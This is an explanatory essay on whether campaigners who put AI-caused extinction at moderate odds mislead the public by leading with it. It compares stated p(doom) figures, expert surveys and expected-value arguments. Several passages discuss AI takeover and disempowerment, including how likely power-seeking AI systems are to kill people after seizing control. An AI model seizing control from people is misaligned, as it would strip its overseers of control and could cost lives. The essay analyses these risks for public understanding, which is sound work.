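# Emphasizing AI Extinction While Thinking It Only Moderately Likely

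## What does it mean to stress extinction while giving it a moderate probability?

Some researchers and campaigners warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. They usually worry about future systems that outperform people at most things that matter and pursue goals nobody intended. Many of them put the chance of extinction at perhaps one in ten, or one in four, but still lead their writing with it. Critics say this misleads the public. For example, someone called Ruth might think there is a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone and write a leaflet headlined "AI could kill us all".

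A critic who knows both facts about Ruth will say that readers will misunderstand her. People don't usually run headlines about things they think won't happen, so someone who reads her leaflet will suppose that she expects AI to kill everyone, even though she thinks the odds are nine to one against it.

Ruth replies that a one in ten chance of everybody dying belongs in the headline, whatever happens in the other nine cases. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a news report from September 2026, supports her by pointing out that almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. If an airline's own engineers gave a plane a one in ten chance of crashing, a notice to passengers should begin with that risk. But the report also supports the critic, because inside an AI lab a 10 percent figure "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented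 technology", which is much less precise than a failure rate measured on real aircraft.

Ruth and her critic are partly addressing different questions. The critic complained about what Ruth's leaflet leads people to believe, while Ruth's reply is about how much attention extinction deserves. Someone could accept either point without the other. Neither point settles how likely extinction is, and the two may even assign it the same probability.

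### What the 10 percent is a probability of

Ruth's 10 percent is a credence, which is how strongly a person believes something, given as a probability between 0 and 100 percent. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* uses the word interchangeably with "degree of belief" and "degree of confidence". Ruth's credence measures only how likely she thinks something is, not how afraid she is of it or how good her evidence is.

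Everyday talk about belief is coarser than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes an all-or-nothing picture, on which a person believes a claim, disbelieves it or suspends judgement. Ruth doesn't fit easily into any of these categories. She doesn't believe that AI will kill everyone, but it seems odd to call her a disbeliever when she wrote that leaflet, and she has hardly suspended judgement if she can give a number. Philosophers have proposed several mutually incompatible ways of translating degrees of belief into yes-or-no belief. So "does Ruth believe that AI will kill us?" has no clear answer, even for someone who knows exactly what she thinks.

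AI researchers informally use p(doom), short for "probability of doom", to mean a person's credence that AI ends in catastrophe. Speakers differ on what counts as doom, by when, and on what conditions. Isaac King's essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists several possible meanings: that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it kills us within 80 to 200 years, that we die shortly after someone builds an AI as generally capable as a person, or that we die shortly after someone builds one far more capable. A commenter on the essay imagined two people who expect nearly the same future, Alice with a p(doom) of 90 percent and Bob with one of 5 percent. Both think AI will very probably take control away from humanity, and neither is thinking of it killing everyone. Their numbers differ because only Alice counts the loss of control as doom.

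Extinction means the death of all humans. People who forecast it tend to add conditions to this definition, such as a deadline or a rule for how to count people who have chosen to live on as software.

An existential catastrophe is the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This wording comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk* gives a similar definition, covering both premature extinction and the drastic, permanent loss of a desirable future. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that philosophers wanted a term wider than extinction because some outcomes that people survive seem about as bad. Her examples include a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently, and a war or pandemic after which a much smaller humanity lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds.

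Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human control over the future, with or without mass death. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) calls this loss of control "disenfranchisement", meaning that humanity no longer influences the shape civilisation takes. The paper distinguishes it from AI systems holding illegitimate power over people and from AI systems taking away people's capacity to build decent lives. A human dictator would not bring about disenfranchisement, because a human would still be making the decisions, but extinction almost certainly would, because no humans would be left to make them. Disempowerment also makes extinction more likely, because it removes from power the people who care whether humanity survives.

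These outcomes overlap without coinciding, and so one honest person can give three different numbers. Suppose Ruth divides up the future as follows. (To keep the sums short, she thinks AI could cause extinction only by first taking control.)

| What happens | Ruth's credence | Extinction | Existential catastrophe | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems take permanent control and everyone dies | 10% | yes | yes | yes |
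| AI systems take permanent control; people survive, but nearly all of humanity's potential is gone | 20% | no | yes | yes |
| AI systems take permanent control; people survive and the future goes well anyway | 10% | no | no | yes |
| A human dictatorship uses AI to make itself permanent | 5% | no | yes | no |
| None of these | 55% | no | no | no |
| **Ruth's total for each term** | | **10%** | **35%** | **40%** |

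The row in which AI systems take over and things go well is needed for people who give that outcome some probability. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper drawing on Bales, points out that several senses of disempowerment could fall well short of existential catastrophe.

Much of the disagreement is over how likely people are to survive under AI control. Ruth's ratio, one takeover in four ending in extinction, matches a guess that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Greenblatt reasons that AI systems with all the power and no wish to keep people alive would end up killing them, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But keeping people alive would probably take well under a billionth of the resources such systems could eventually reach, so even a faint preference for human survival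 might be enough. He still expects about half of the people alive at the time to die. A commenter under the notes accepted the logic but gave at most a 10 to 15 percent chance that the systems would care even a little, which pushes the share of takeovers ending in extinction far above a quarter. Greenblatt thinks that moderate disagreements over this share shouldn't much change what anyone does about the risk, because the survivors would have lost control of the future either way. That may be right for someone deciding what research to fund, but the share would probably matter to a person reading Ruth's leaflet to find out whether her children are going to die.

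The gap between the terms can be far wider than in Ruth's estimates. *low p x risk as the bailey for low p doom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a p(doom) of 20 percent is compatible with a 90 to 98 percent chance of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. If AI systems kept nearly all of the reachable universe and left humanity the Solar System, many people wouldn't call that doom, even though humanity would have lost most of its potential. Several commenters objected that "existential" should mean a threat to existence, as it does when a country calls a war existential. Either way, Ruth can truthfully answer 10, 35 or 40 percent depending on what she is asked, but she can't honestly present the 40 percent as the chance that everyone dies.

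### The chance if someone builds it, and the chance all told

Ruth's 10 percent is her unconditional probability, which takes into account every way the future might go. Governments might stop the most dangerous projects, progress might stall, or researchers might work out how to make very capable systems safe. A conditional probability is how likely an outcome is if something else happens first. In this debate, the condition is usually that someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything, on the current path and without much better safety methods.

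Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone builds such an AI. If someone does, she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it takes permanent control, and if it takes control, a 25 percent chance that everyone dies. Multiplying the three gives a 10 percent chance of extinction. If she assumes that someone will build it, her other two estimates stay the same, but the chance of extinction rises to 20 percent.

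Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, builds a well-known estimate on the same pattern. It uses six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. The first is that AI systems with the relevant abilities become feasible by 2070, the second is that people have strong incentives to build them, and the later ones lead up to the disempowerment of more or less all of humanity. Carlsmith's estimate was about 5 percent, which he raised to more than 10 percent in 2022. Assuming the early premises are true would increase the figure, for the same reason that Ruth's doubles. The last premise is that the disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, so the estimate is a credence in existential catastrophe by one particular route, and it is a mistake to quote it as the chance that AI kills everyone.

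Some of the starkest warnings are conditional. When the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whether superhuman AI would kill us all, he said yes, if we build it "using anything remotely like modern methods" and with today's poor understanding. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI (alignment is the work of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend), said in a statement quoted by Axios that he expects permanent loss of control if superintelligence arrives without better alignment, and that if this happens, "most people could die". Even after a loss of control, then, he describes the deaths as possible rather than expected, and as the deaths of most people rather than all. Neither man gives an overall probability in his statement, and a listener can't work one out without knowing how likely the speaker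 thinks the conditions are.

This affects what a campaigner can fairly write in a leaflet. A second campaigner might be 95 percent sure that superintelligence built on the current path would kill everyone, but think there is only a one in ten chance that the world will be reckless enough to build it. Ignoring other routes to extinction, her overall probability of extinction is 9.5 percent, practically the same as Ruth's. "If we build this, we die" accurately summarizes the second campaigner's view but not Ruth's, since Ruth thinks people would more likely than not survive even if it were built.

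### What the leaflet asserts and what it stresses

"AI could kill us all" means only that it is possible for AI to kill everyone. Ruth believes what she has asserted, and she would still believe it if she put the chance at one in a thousand. So if the leaflet misleads anybody, the literal content of that sentence is probably not the reason.

The problem may lie in the emphasis, meaning the prominence a message gives to an outcome through its headline, order, space and repetition. Suppose Ruth prints a second version of her leaflet with exactly the same sentences, but opens with fraud and lost jobs and puts "AI could kill us all" in small type in the sixth paragraph. A fact-checker going line by line would pass both leaflets or fail both. But the two would probably leave different impressions of what Ruth is afraid of and how likely she thinks it is, and the charge against her is about that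 difference.

Stressing extinction is different from lying about one's credence. If Ruth told a reporter that she put extinction at 50 percent, or changed her headline to "AI will kill us all", she would be misreporting her own view, which is obviously wrong whatever one thinks about emphasis. The leaflet is puzzling only because she has not misreported her view.

She could also be wrong about the risk, which is a separate problem from conveying her estimate badly. If a better-informed person would say one in ten thousand, the leaflet would frighten people for no good reason however carefully Ruth had worded it, and the remedy would be better arguments about AI. If the best-informed estimate were instead 60 percent, readers who came away thinking that AI will probably kill everyone would be closer to the truth than Ruth is, but her leaflet would still have led them to a conclusion she rejects.

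### Where "moderate" begins and ends

A moderate credence here means an overall probability of roughly 1 to 30 percent that AI causes extinction. That is too high to ignore but too low for the person who holds it to expect extinction. Neither boundary marks a sharp change. Speakers at 2 percent and 28 percent have the same problem, though the critic's complaint applies more strongly to the speaker at 2 percent, whose view is further from what the critic fears readers will think it is.

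The complaint hardly applies to an author who puts the probability of extinction at 95 percent. Readers who take her headline to mean that she expects everyone to die have understood her. If anything, "could" understates her view, and her temptation is to soften her language to sound reasonable. Most of the argument with her will be about whether she has grounds for such confidence. The case is less clear at 50 percent, but a reader who thinks the author half expects the end of humanity has roughly understood her.

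When someone puts the probability of extinction below 1 percent, the gap between her headline and her belief is very large, but other questions come up first. If she puts it at one in a thousand, she has to explain why a leaflet should lead with extinction rather than with harms she thinks are far more probable. She also has to explain how she can tell one in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand for an event that has never happened.

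## How do advocates' public messages compare with the probabilities they give?

The best-known warning about AI and extinction gives no probability. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, released on 30 May 2023, is a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. About 350 people signed it at the start. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

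The Center kept the statement short because, it explained, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might help them do so. Brevity also kept the signatories together, since every extra clause would have given somebody a reason not to sign, and a probability would have put off a great many. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, lists well-known people's p(doom) estimates, including above 80 percent for Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, 20 percent for Bengio, and 10 to 20 percent for Hinton. On these figures, Hendrycks is the only one of the three who could have signed a sentence predicting that AI will probably end in catastrophe.

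At least one signatory had hardly meant to comment on extinction. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, wrote on his blog soon afterwards that he had focused on the 22-word statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not on the word "extinction". His case shows that readers can infer little from a signature about how likely the signer thinks extinction is. One reader suggested that a survey of the signatories' own probabilities would have been more useful than a petition. Such a survey would at least have shown how much the signatories disagreed.

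### The same number with different emphasis

Hinton is probably the closest real counterpart to Ruth. He left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and told BBC radio in December 2024 that he saw a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. The blogger Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, quotes an earlier, much wider range from him, "between 10% and 50%". Hinton means extinction when he gives these numbers. Anyone who concluded from his change of career that he expects AI to kill everyone would be mistaken about his stated view, but he gives the numbers freely.

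Elon Musk's estimate is close to Hinton's. Axios reports that he has put the risk as high as 20 percent. At the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, in March 2024, Musk said he probably agreed with Hinton that there was a 10 or 20 percent chance of AI ending humanity. But he added that the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one, and he has gone on building AI. So the two men have given the public opposite impressions of what to expect, despite roughly equal estimates. How much a speaker emphasizes extinction depends on what he thinks people should do, as well as on how likely he thinks extinction is.

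Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, leaves less room for misunderstanding because he says both how likely he thinks extinction is and how much he thinks that likelihood matters. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that he sees at least a 10 percent chance of AI leading to human extinction, a figure he called "ridiculously high".

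Prominent advocates who publicly give a higher probability than they privately hold are hard to find. Public messages tend to diverge from advocates' probabilities when the warning is repeated without the number. In the headline of Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), for example, nine experts warn that AI "Could Kill Us All Very Soon", which is as consistent with a probability of 10 percent as with one of 90 percent.

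### When the number isn't about everyone dying

The gap is wider when people quote the probability of one outcome as if it were the probability of another. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could cover extinction, but also a permanent dictatorship or a terrible war. The range of 10 to 25 percent he gave on a podcast in 2023 was for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, including through people misusing AI and conflicts that AI might set off. Similarly, Bengio told Australia's ABC in July 2023 that his 20 percent was the probability of things turning out "catastrophic".

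*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists both men's figures directly beneath a sentence about extinction risk. It warns that "doom" can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, but a reader who skims the list will wrongly think Amodei has said the chance of everyone dying is up to one in four.

Paul Christiano's case is the best documented, because he published the parts of his estimate separately. The list gives him 46 percent. Alexander quotes a remark to much the same effect, in which Christiano gave a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after the arrival of human-level AI. In a post of April 2023 Christiano set out what he meant:

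| What happens | Christiano's credence |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over, either the ones humans build or later ones that those systems build | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete | 20% |
| – because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| – for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years | 46% |

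Christiano's 46 percent probability of "doom" includes a 20 percent chance that most people die. The other 26 points cover futures in which most people survive, either under AI control or after humanity has ruined its prospects in some other way, for example by creating a permanent dystopia. The 20 percent includes outcomes in which some people survive, and he gave no figure for literal extinction. If Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 guess is right and one takeover in four kills everyone, Christiano's 22 percent chance of takeover implies a 5.5 percent chance of extinction by that route, about an eighth of his figure for doom.

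Christiano was careful about the difference, but most of the people who quoted him weren't. The same thing happened in September 2026, when he wrote of a "meaningful risk" that humanity would catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term. Chivers (2026) reported this under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. The headline isn't absurd, given his remark that most people could die, but his warning was about losing control.

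Advocates sometimes blur the difference between extinction and other AI catastrophes. Some people in AI safety jokingly call their cause "notkilleveryoneism", meaning stopping AI from killing everyone. In one forum discussion, a critic who thinks there is a substantial chance of at least a billion deaths objected that the name is misleading if an AI takeover wouldn't typically kill everyone. He compared it to someone who works on containing Vladimir Putin describing the job as stopping Putin from killing everybody in the United States. He thought "kill literally everyone" was a convenient phrase for telling the story but made it less accurate.

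The writer he was addressing then searched his own work and found that when he used the word "extinction", he nearly always said something vague, such as that there is a serious extinction risk that people should reduce, and hardly ever gave a probability. He conceded that he should consider whether he thought extinction was much less likely than takeover. This is a small piece of evidence, but it comes from an advocate checking his own record, and it closely resembles Ruth's leaflet.

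### Conditions and dates

Christiano's "50/50" is conditional on someone building human-level AI. His 46 percent is also conditional, because it covers the ten years after powerful AI arrives. A headline that shortens either figure to "50 percent chance of doom" leaves out that condition.

The period an estimate covers matters about as much. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put extinction above 10 percent within the next decade, Hinton's range covers thirty years, and many published figures have no date at all. If the risk were the same every year, a 10 percent chance of extinction over ten years would become about 65 percent over a century, because humanity would have to survive ten such decades. Constant risk is a simplification, but the calculation shows how much two people who both answer "10 percent" can differ. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies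 a book on AI and extinction, urges caution about direct comparison for these reasons.

### What the surveys of AI researchers asked

Famous people's estimates might be unrepresentative, so advocates often point to surveys of AI researchers. The main ones come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports predictions made in October 2023 by 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Nearly all the questions repeated those from the 2016 and 2022 surveys (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

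Half the respondents put the chance of something like extinction at 5 percent or more. But the surveyors asked about it in four ways, and none of the four was simply "will AI kill everyone?":

| What the researchers gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
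| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcomes | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the exact question wording for the top row, and *AI Impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in AI* has the results for the bottom row. Three of the four questions combine extinction with disempowerment, so the answers don't show how much of the 5 percent is for extinction. A researcher who was sure that people would survive any AI takeover, but saw a 5 percent chance of permanent disempowerment, would have answered 5 percent.

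News reports mostly dropped the second half. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the January 2024 headlines as variations on a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Even *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls the 14.4 percent in the table a mean "extinction risk". It also uses the mean, which is nearly three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. The mean and the median are both legitimate summaries of the same answers, so an advocate or a sceptic can pick whichever suits their case.

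The 10 percent median is odd, because failing to control AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways put together. Different people answered each version, but AI Impacts assigned them at random, so the most likely explanation is that mentioning loss of control made the danger easier to imagine. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, finds that framing has large effects in expert surveys of this kind in general. The figures show that many researchers don't regard the risk as negligible, but they are probably too rough to distinguish 5 percent from 10 percent.

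Several researchers complained to Scientific American about the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American society for AI research, declined to take part because he thought many of them came from a "doomer" perspective. Some questions asked respondents to assume that someone will eventually build high-level machine intelligence, which not every researcher accepts. The question in the bottom row is one of these, so its 9 percent is a conditional probability. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

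Other critics worried that the respondents were unrepresentative. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, and 15 percent replied. If frightened researchers were more likely to reply than relaxed ones, the results would exaggerate the profession's fears. Self-selection can raise the average in this way. When organisers put an adapted version of the question to the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, the average answer was 50.5 percent, although that audience also differed from the researchers in other ways and answered more than two years later.

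Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers these critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit when extinction came up. Grace also looked at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5 percent.

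In January 2024, Christiano tried to estimate the size of the possible bias in the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. About 40 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more. If worried researchers were three times as likely as others to take part, the true share would still be about 18 percent. Christiano thought a threefold effect was implausibly large for a survey presented as being about progress in AI.

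These replies are a fairly good answer to the suspicion that alarmed people dominated the survey, but a weaker one to Dietterich's other complaint, that most respondents weren't doing a careful risk analysis. If people who have barely considered the subject give the same median as everyone else, many of the answers are probably quick guesses. Grace more or less accepts this. She sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and values them mainly as proof that some people in the field also worry about extinction.

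AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Alexander reports that it covered 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". So the median was at least 10 percent, compared with 5 percent on the main 2023 question. Opinion may well have shifted, but one version of the question had already produced a median of 10 percent in 2023, so only answers to identical wordings can safely be compared. The question also still combines extinction with disempowerment.

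People who work on these risks full-time give higher probabilities, though many are still moderate. Among the 59 attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security who let the organisers share their answers, the median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent.

### The charge that advocates say too little

Nate Soares, in a 2025 essay on courage, made a complaint common within AI safety, that people who fear extinction talk about something milder in public. In his experience, people whose real worry is the race to superintelligence often talk to politicians about AI helping terrorists make biological weapons, because they expect this to be better received. Soares thinks it often isn't, and that listeners can tell when speakers are embarrassed by their views. He had wanted supporters of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in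 2024, to present it openly as a response to the threat of extinction.

Soares thinks arguments over whether the risk is 25 or 90 percent make this worse. When an official asks how bad things look and the expert starts weighing one estimate against the other, the official hears only that the expert is unsure. Soares wants the expert to begin with what both camps agree on, that companies are recklessly trying to build something they don't understand.

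One commenter, who put himself nearer the 25 percent end, said he couldn't honestly tell people the race was "ridiculous and should stop" without adding what kind of stop he wanted, because he thought some ways of stopping would make matters much worse. Another agreed with Soares about speaking without shame but rejected the message that everyone dies, and suggested saying instead that the threat is real and that society should do more about it. That suggestion seems the better reading of Soares's advice for someone who thinks extinction is only moderately likely, and Soares says he doesn't want anyone to feign certainty.

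Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, and Gabriel Alfour had put the charge more harshly in October 2023, in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They argued that people who disguise their beliefs about the danger for supposedly strategic reasons are lying, and that the public can't respond sensibly to a threat that experts conceal. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) reported that experts had warned his campaign group, ControlAI, that politicians would not be receptive to warnings about extinction, and that some had recommended discussing "current issues" instead. In little more than a year, the group briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 backed its campaign.

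Those figures are good evidence that the experts misjudged politicians, but they don't show that the experts were hiding their beliefs. Someone might avoid the subject because he thinks extinction is unlikely, or because he wants a particular law passed and thinks the argument is unnecessary.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasted the title's claim about superintelligence with a milder message, that the outcome is hard to predict but the chance of everyone dying is worryingly high. He suspected that people chose the milder wording largely to stay respectable. Luke Muehlhauser, who works at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, replied that the milder wording was closer to what he believed.

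Muehlhauser distinguished two credences. Since 2010, his "inside view", based on his own assessment of the arguments, has been that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. His all-things-considered view also takes account of how badly people predict unfamiliar technologies and of what other thoughtful people believe, and it has not consistently reached "probably". When he writes cautiously, he is therefore reporting his overall view accurately, though a colleague who had heard only his inside view might think he was understating it.

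Hinton has described a similar split, and his case is better evidence for the charge. In a question-and-answer session in June 2024, he said he personally thought the existential risk was above 50 percent, but gave 10 to 20 percent to take account of the many people who disagreed with him. Moving towards the opinions of informed people is reasonable, and Hinton was open about doing it. But most people who heard the 10 to 20 percent on the radio won't have known that his personal estimate was several times higher.

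Other evidence of understatement is mostly second-hand. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation drew wide attention in September 2026, wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. A commenter on Soares's essay pointed out a public example. *AI 2027* is a scenario with an ending in which AI kills almost everybody, but its writers sometimes refer to this as AI that "could move against humans".

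*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* quotes a writer who made a broader version of the complaint, that the public tone of machine-learning researchers was "wildly out of step" with a survey in which half of respondents gave a 10 percent chance or more. The reply was that a person's answer on a questionnaire may not be their view after considering everything. More researchers may now be speaking up. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

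If fear of looking foolish pushed people's public estimates down, anonymous estimates ought to be higher. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* found little sign of this, since three earlier anonymous surveys had all produced notably lower figures than the one under discussion. The surveys polled different groups, so the test is weak, but it gives no support to the idea that people are privately much more pessimistic than they say. Social pressure can also push public estimates up. Someone in the effective altruism movement, which funds much of the work on AI risk, pointed out that sceptics there face pressure to take extinction seriously, and may say "worryingly high chance" to be polite when they privately think the idea is nonsense.

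### Which gap the evidence supports

The gap in outcome is the best documented of these gaps. Christiano's breakdown, Amodei's wording and the survey questions are on record, and anyone can compare them with the headlines and lists that present the estimates as probabilities of extinction. Journalists and compilers did much of this relabeling, so advocates deserve less of the blame. But that doesn't correct the impression of readers who have already seen the headlines.

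Some advocates probably also understate their views, perhaps often. But apart from Hinton's remark, the evidence is largely what people say about their colleagues' private opinions, and Muehlhauser's reply shows that an observer can easily mistake real uncertainty for timidity. There is even less evidence that advocates quote higher probabilities than they believe.

One person's messages can also mislead in both directions. A researcher who thinks existential catastrophe is 35 percent likely and extinction 10 percent likely might tell a minister only about "serious risks" and then sign an open letter about extinction. The minister would underestimate how worried she is, while readers of the letter might overestimate how likely she thinks extinction is.

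## Does a moderate probability justify putting extinction first?

Ruth can defend her leaflet by saying that a one in ten chance of everyone dying matters more than a near certainty of something much smaller. This defence relies on expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with a one in ten chance of winning $100 has an expected value of $10, and in the same way a one in ten chance of 100 deaths counts as ten expected deaths. Written out, the defence goes like this:

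1. There is a moderate chance, say 10 percent, that AI will kill everyone.
2. Everyone dying would be far worse than the other harms AI might do.
3. The weight a harm deserves in a decision is how bad it would be multiplied by how much the decision changes its probability.
4. People can make extinction less likely at a tolerable cost.
5. So preventing extinction deserves more weight in decisions about AI than preventing likelier but smaller harms.

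The world had nearly 8.2 billion people in mid-2024, according to UN DESA's *Growing or shrinking?* (2024), so even a small chance of extinction means many expected deaths. A 0.006 percent chance means about 500,000, the same as a 50 percent chance of a disaster that kills one million people. Ruth's 10 percent means 820 million, more than 1,600 times as many.

The decision depends on how far somebody can shift these probabilities. If a new law cut the chance of extinction by one tenth of a percentage point, from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, it would save 8.2 million lives in expectation. Preventing the smaller disaster altogether would save 500,000. Ruth should therefore prefer the law, unless she thinks it would cut the chance of extinction by less than about 0.006 percentage points. If nobody can reduce the chance of extinction, the argument fails at the fourth premise, however high her credence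 is.

### Counting only people alive now

This kind of reasoning works without any concern for the very distant future, though many people associate the two. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit test that American agencies use for road safety and pollution rules. They consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and define a global catastrophe as anything that kills at least five billion people.

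They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Ord gets the AI figure by multiplying a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by a 20 percent chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. Together the three risks come to about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade if the risk is constant. An average American's chance of dying in one of these catastrophes over the next decade is then about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

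But Ord's 10 percent is for existential catastrophes, and people could survive some of those. Shulman and Thornley treat all of it as a chance that at least five billion people die, so their 1 percent is probably somewhat too high for anyone who thinks many AI takeovers would leave most people alive.

Their main calculation doesn't depend on that figure. They list measures against all three dangers that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that these would cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation has three steps:

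- A catastrophe that killed five billion of at most nine billion people would kill at least five Americans in nine, so the cut saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- The Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of saving one life is $7 million, which makes those lives worth $1.27 trillion.
- The benefit might come only at the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion.

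The measures pass the test even though the calculation leaves out everyone outside the United States. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a more realistic reduction, which would make the case several times stronger.

Most of the $400 billion would go to preventing pandemics, and they allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On their assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Someone who thinks AI extinction is only 1 percent likely could easily believe the spending would lower the risk by that much.

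This is a strong argument for spending money on AI safety, but it doesn't single out extinction. If only people now alive count, the death of all 8.2 billion is about 1.6 times as bad as the death of five billion. A leaflet headlined "AI could kill billions" would work as well, and its claim would be at least as likely. To insist on "all of us", Ruth must either think that a disaster that killed billions would probably kill everyone or care about what is lost when nobody is left.

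### Adding future generations

Extinction also prevents everyone who would have lived later from existing. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book of the same name, Ord points out that a typical species lasts about a million years and that humanity is only about 200,000 years old. The Earth should remain habitable to complex life for another 500 million to a billion years. He thinks humanity may be living through the most dangerous period it will ever face, and that if it survives, there is almost no limit to what later generations could achieve.

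Nick Bostrom supposes that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, each living for a century, which makes ten million billion future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. By the same calculation, the law that saved 8.2 million living people would be worth ten trillion lives.

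Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that this reduction is larger than it sounds. Humanity would have to survive ten million centuries for all those lives to be lived. To have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, it would have to keep the risk of extinction at or below roughly two in a million per century, whereas many people who worry about these dangers put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent. People today may be able to make their own century safer, but they have little control over later ones.

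If the danger never falls, saving humanity from AI may only leave it to die of something else fairly soon. In a model on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, humanity faces a constant 20 percent risk per century and lasts about five centuries on average. Removing this century's risk entirely would then be worth at most five times the value of a single century. The more pessimistic someone is about the risk in every century, the less there is to gain from surviving this one. This objection doesn't apply to Ord's view, because he expects the danger to pass. It wouldn't apply to Ruth's either if she thinks humanity will be fairly safe once it gets past AI, but she would need reasons for thinking so.

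Shulman and Thornley raise a political difficulty for the view that the non-existence of future people is an overwhelming loss. On that view, even a minute reduction in extinction risk would justify almost any sacrifice by people now alive. A government that acted on it might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, and voters would vote it out. People who value future generations can avoid that conclusion by also believing in limits on what a government may demand of its citizens. But a campaigner writing for the general public hardly needs to discuss this, since most readers already have a good reason not to want everyone to die.

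### Pascal's mugging

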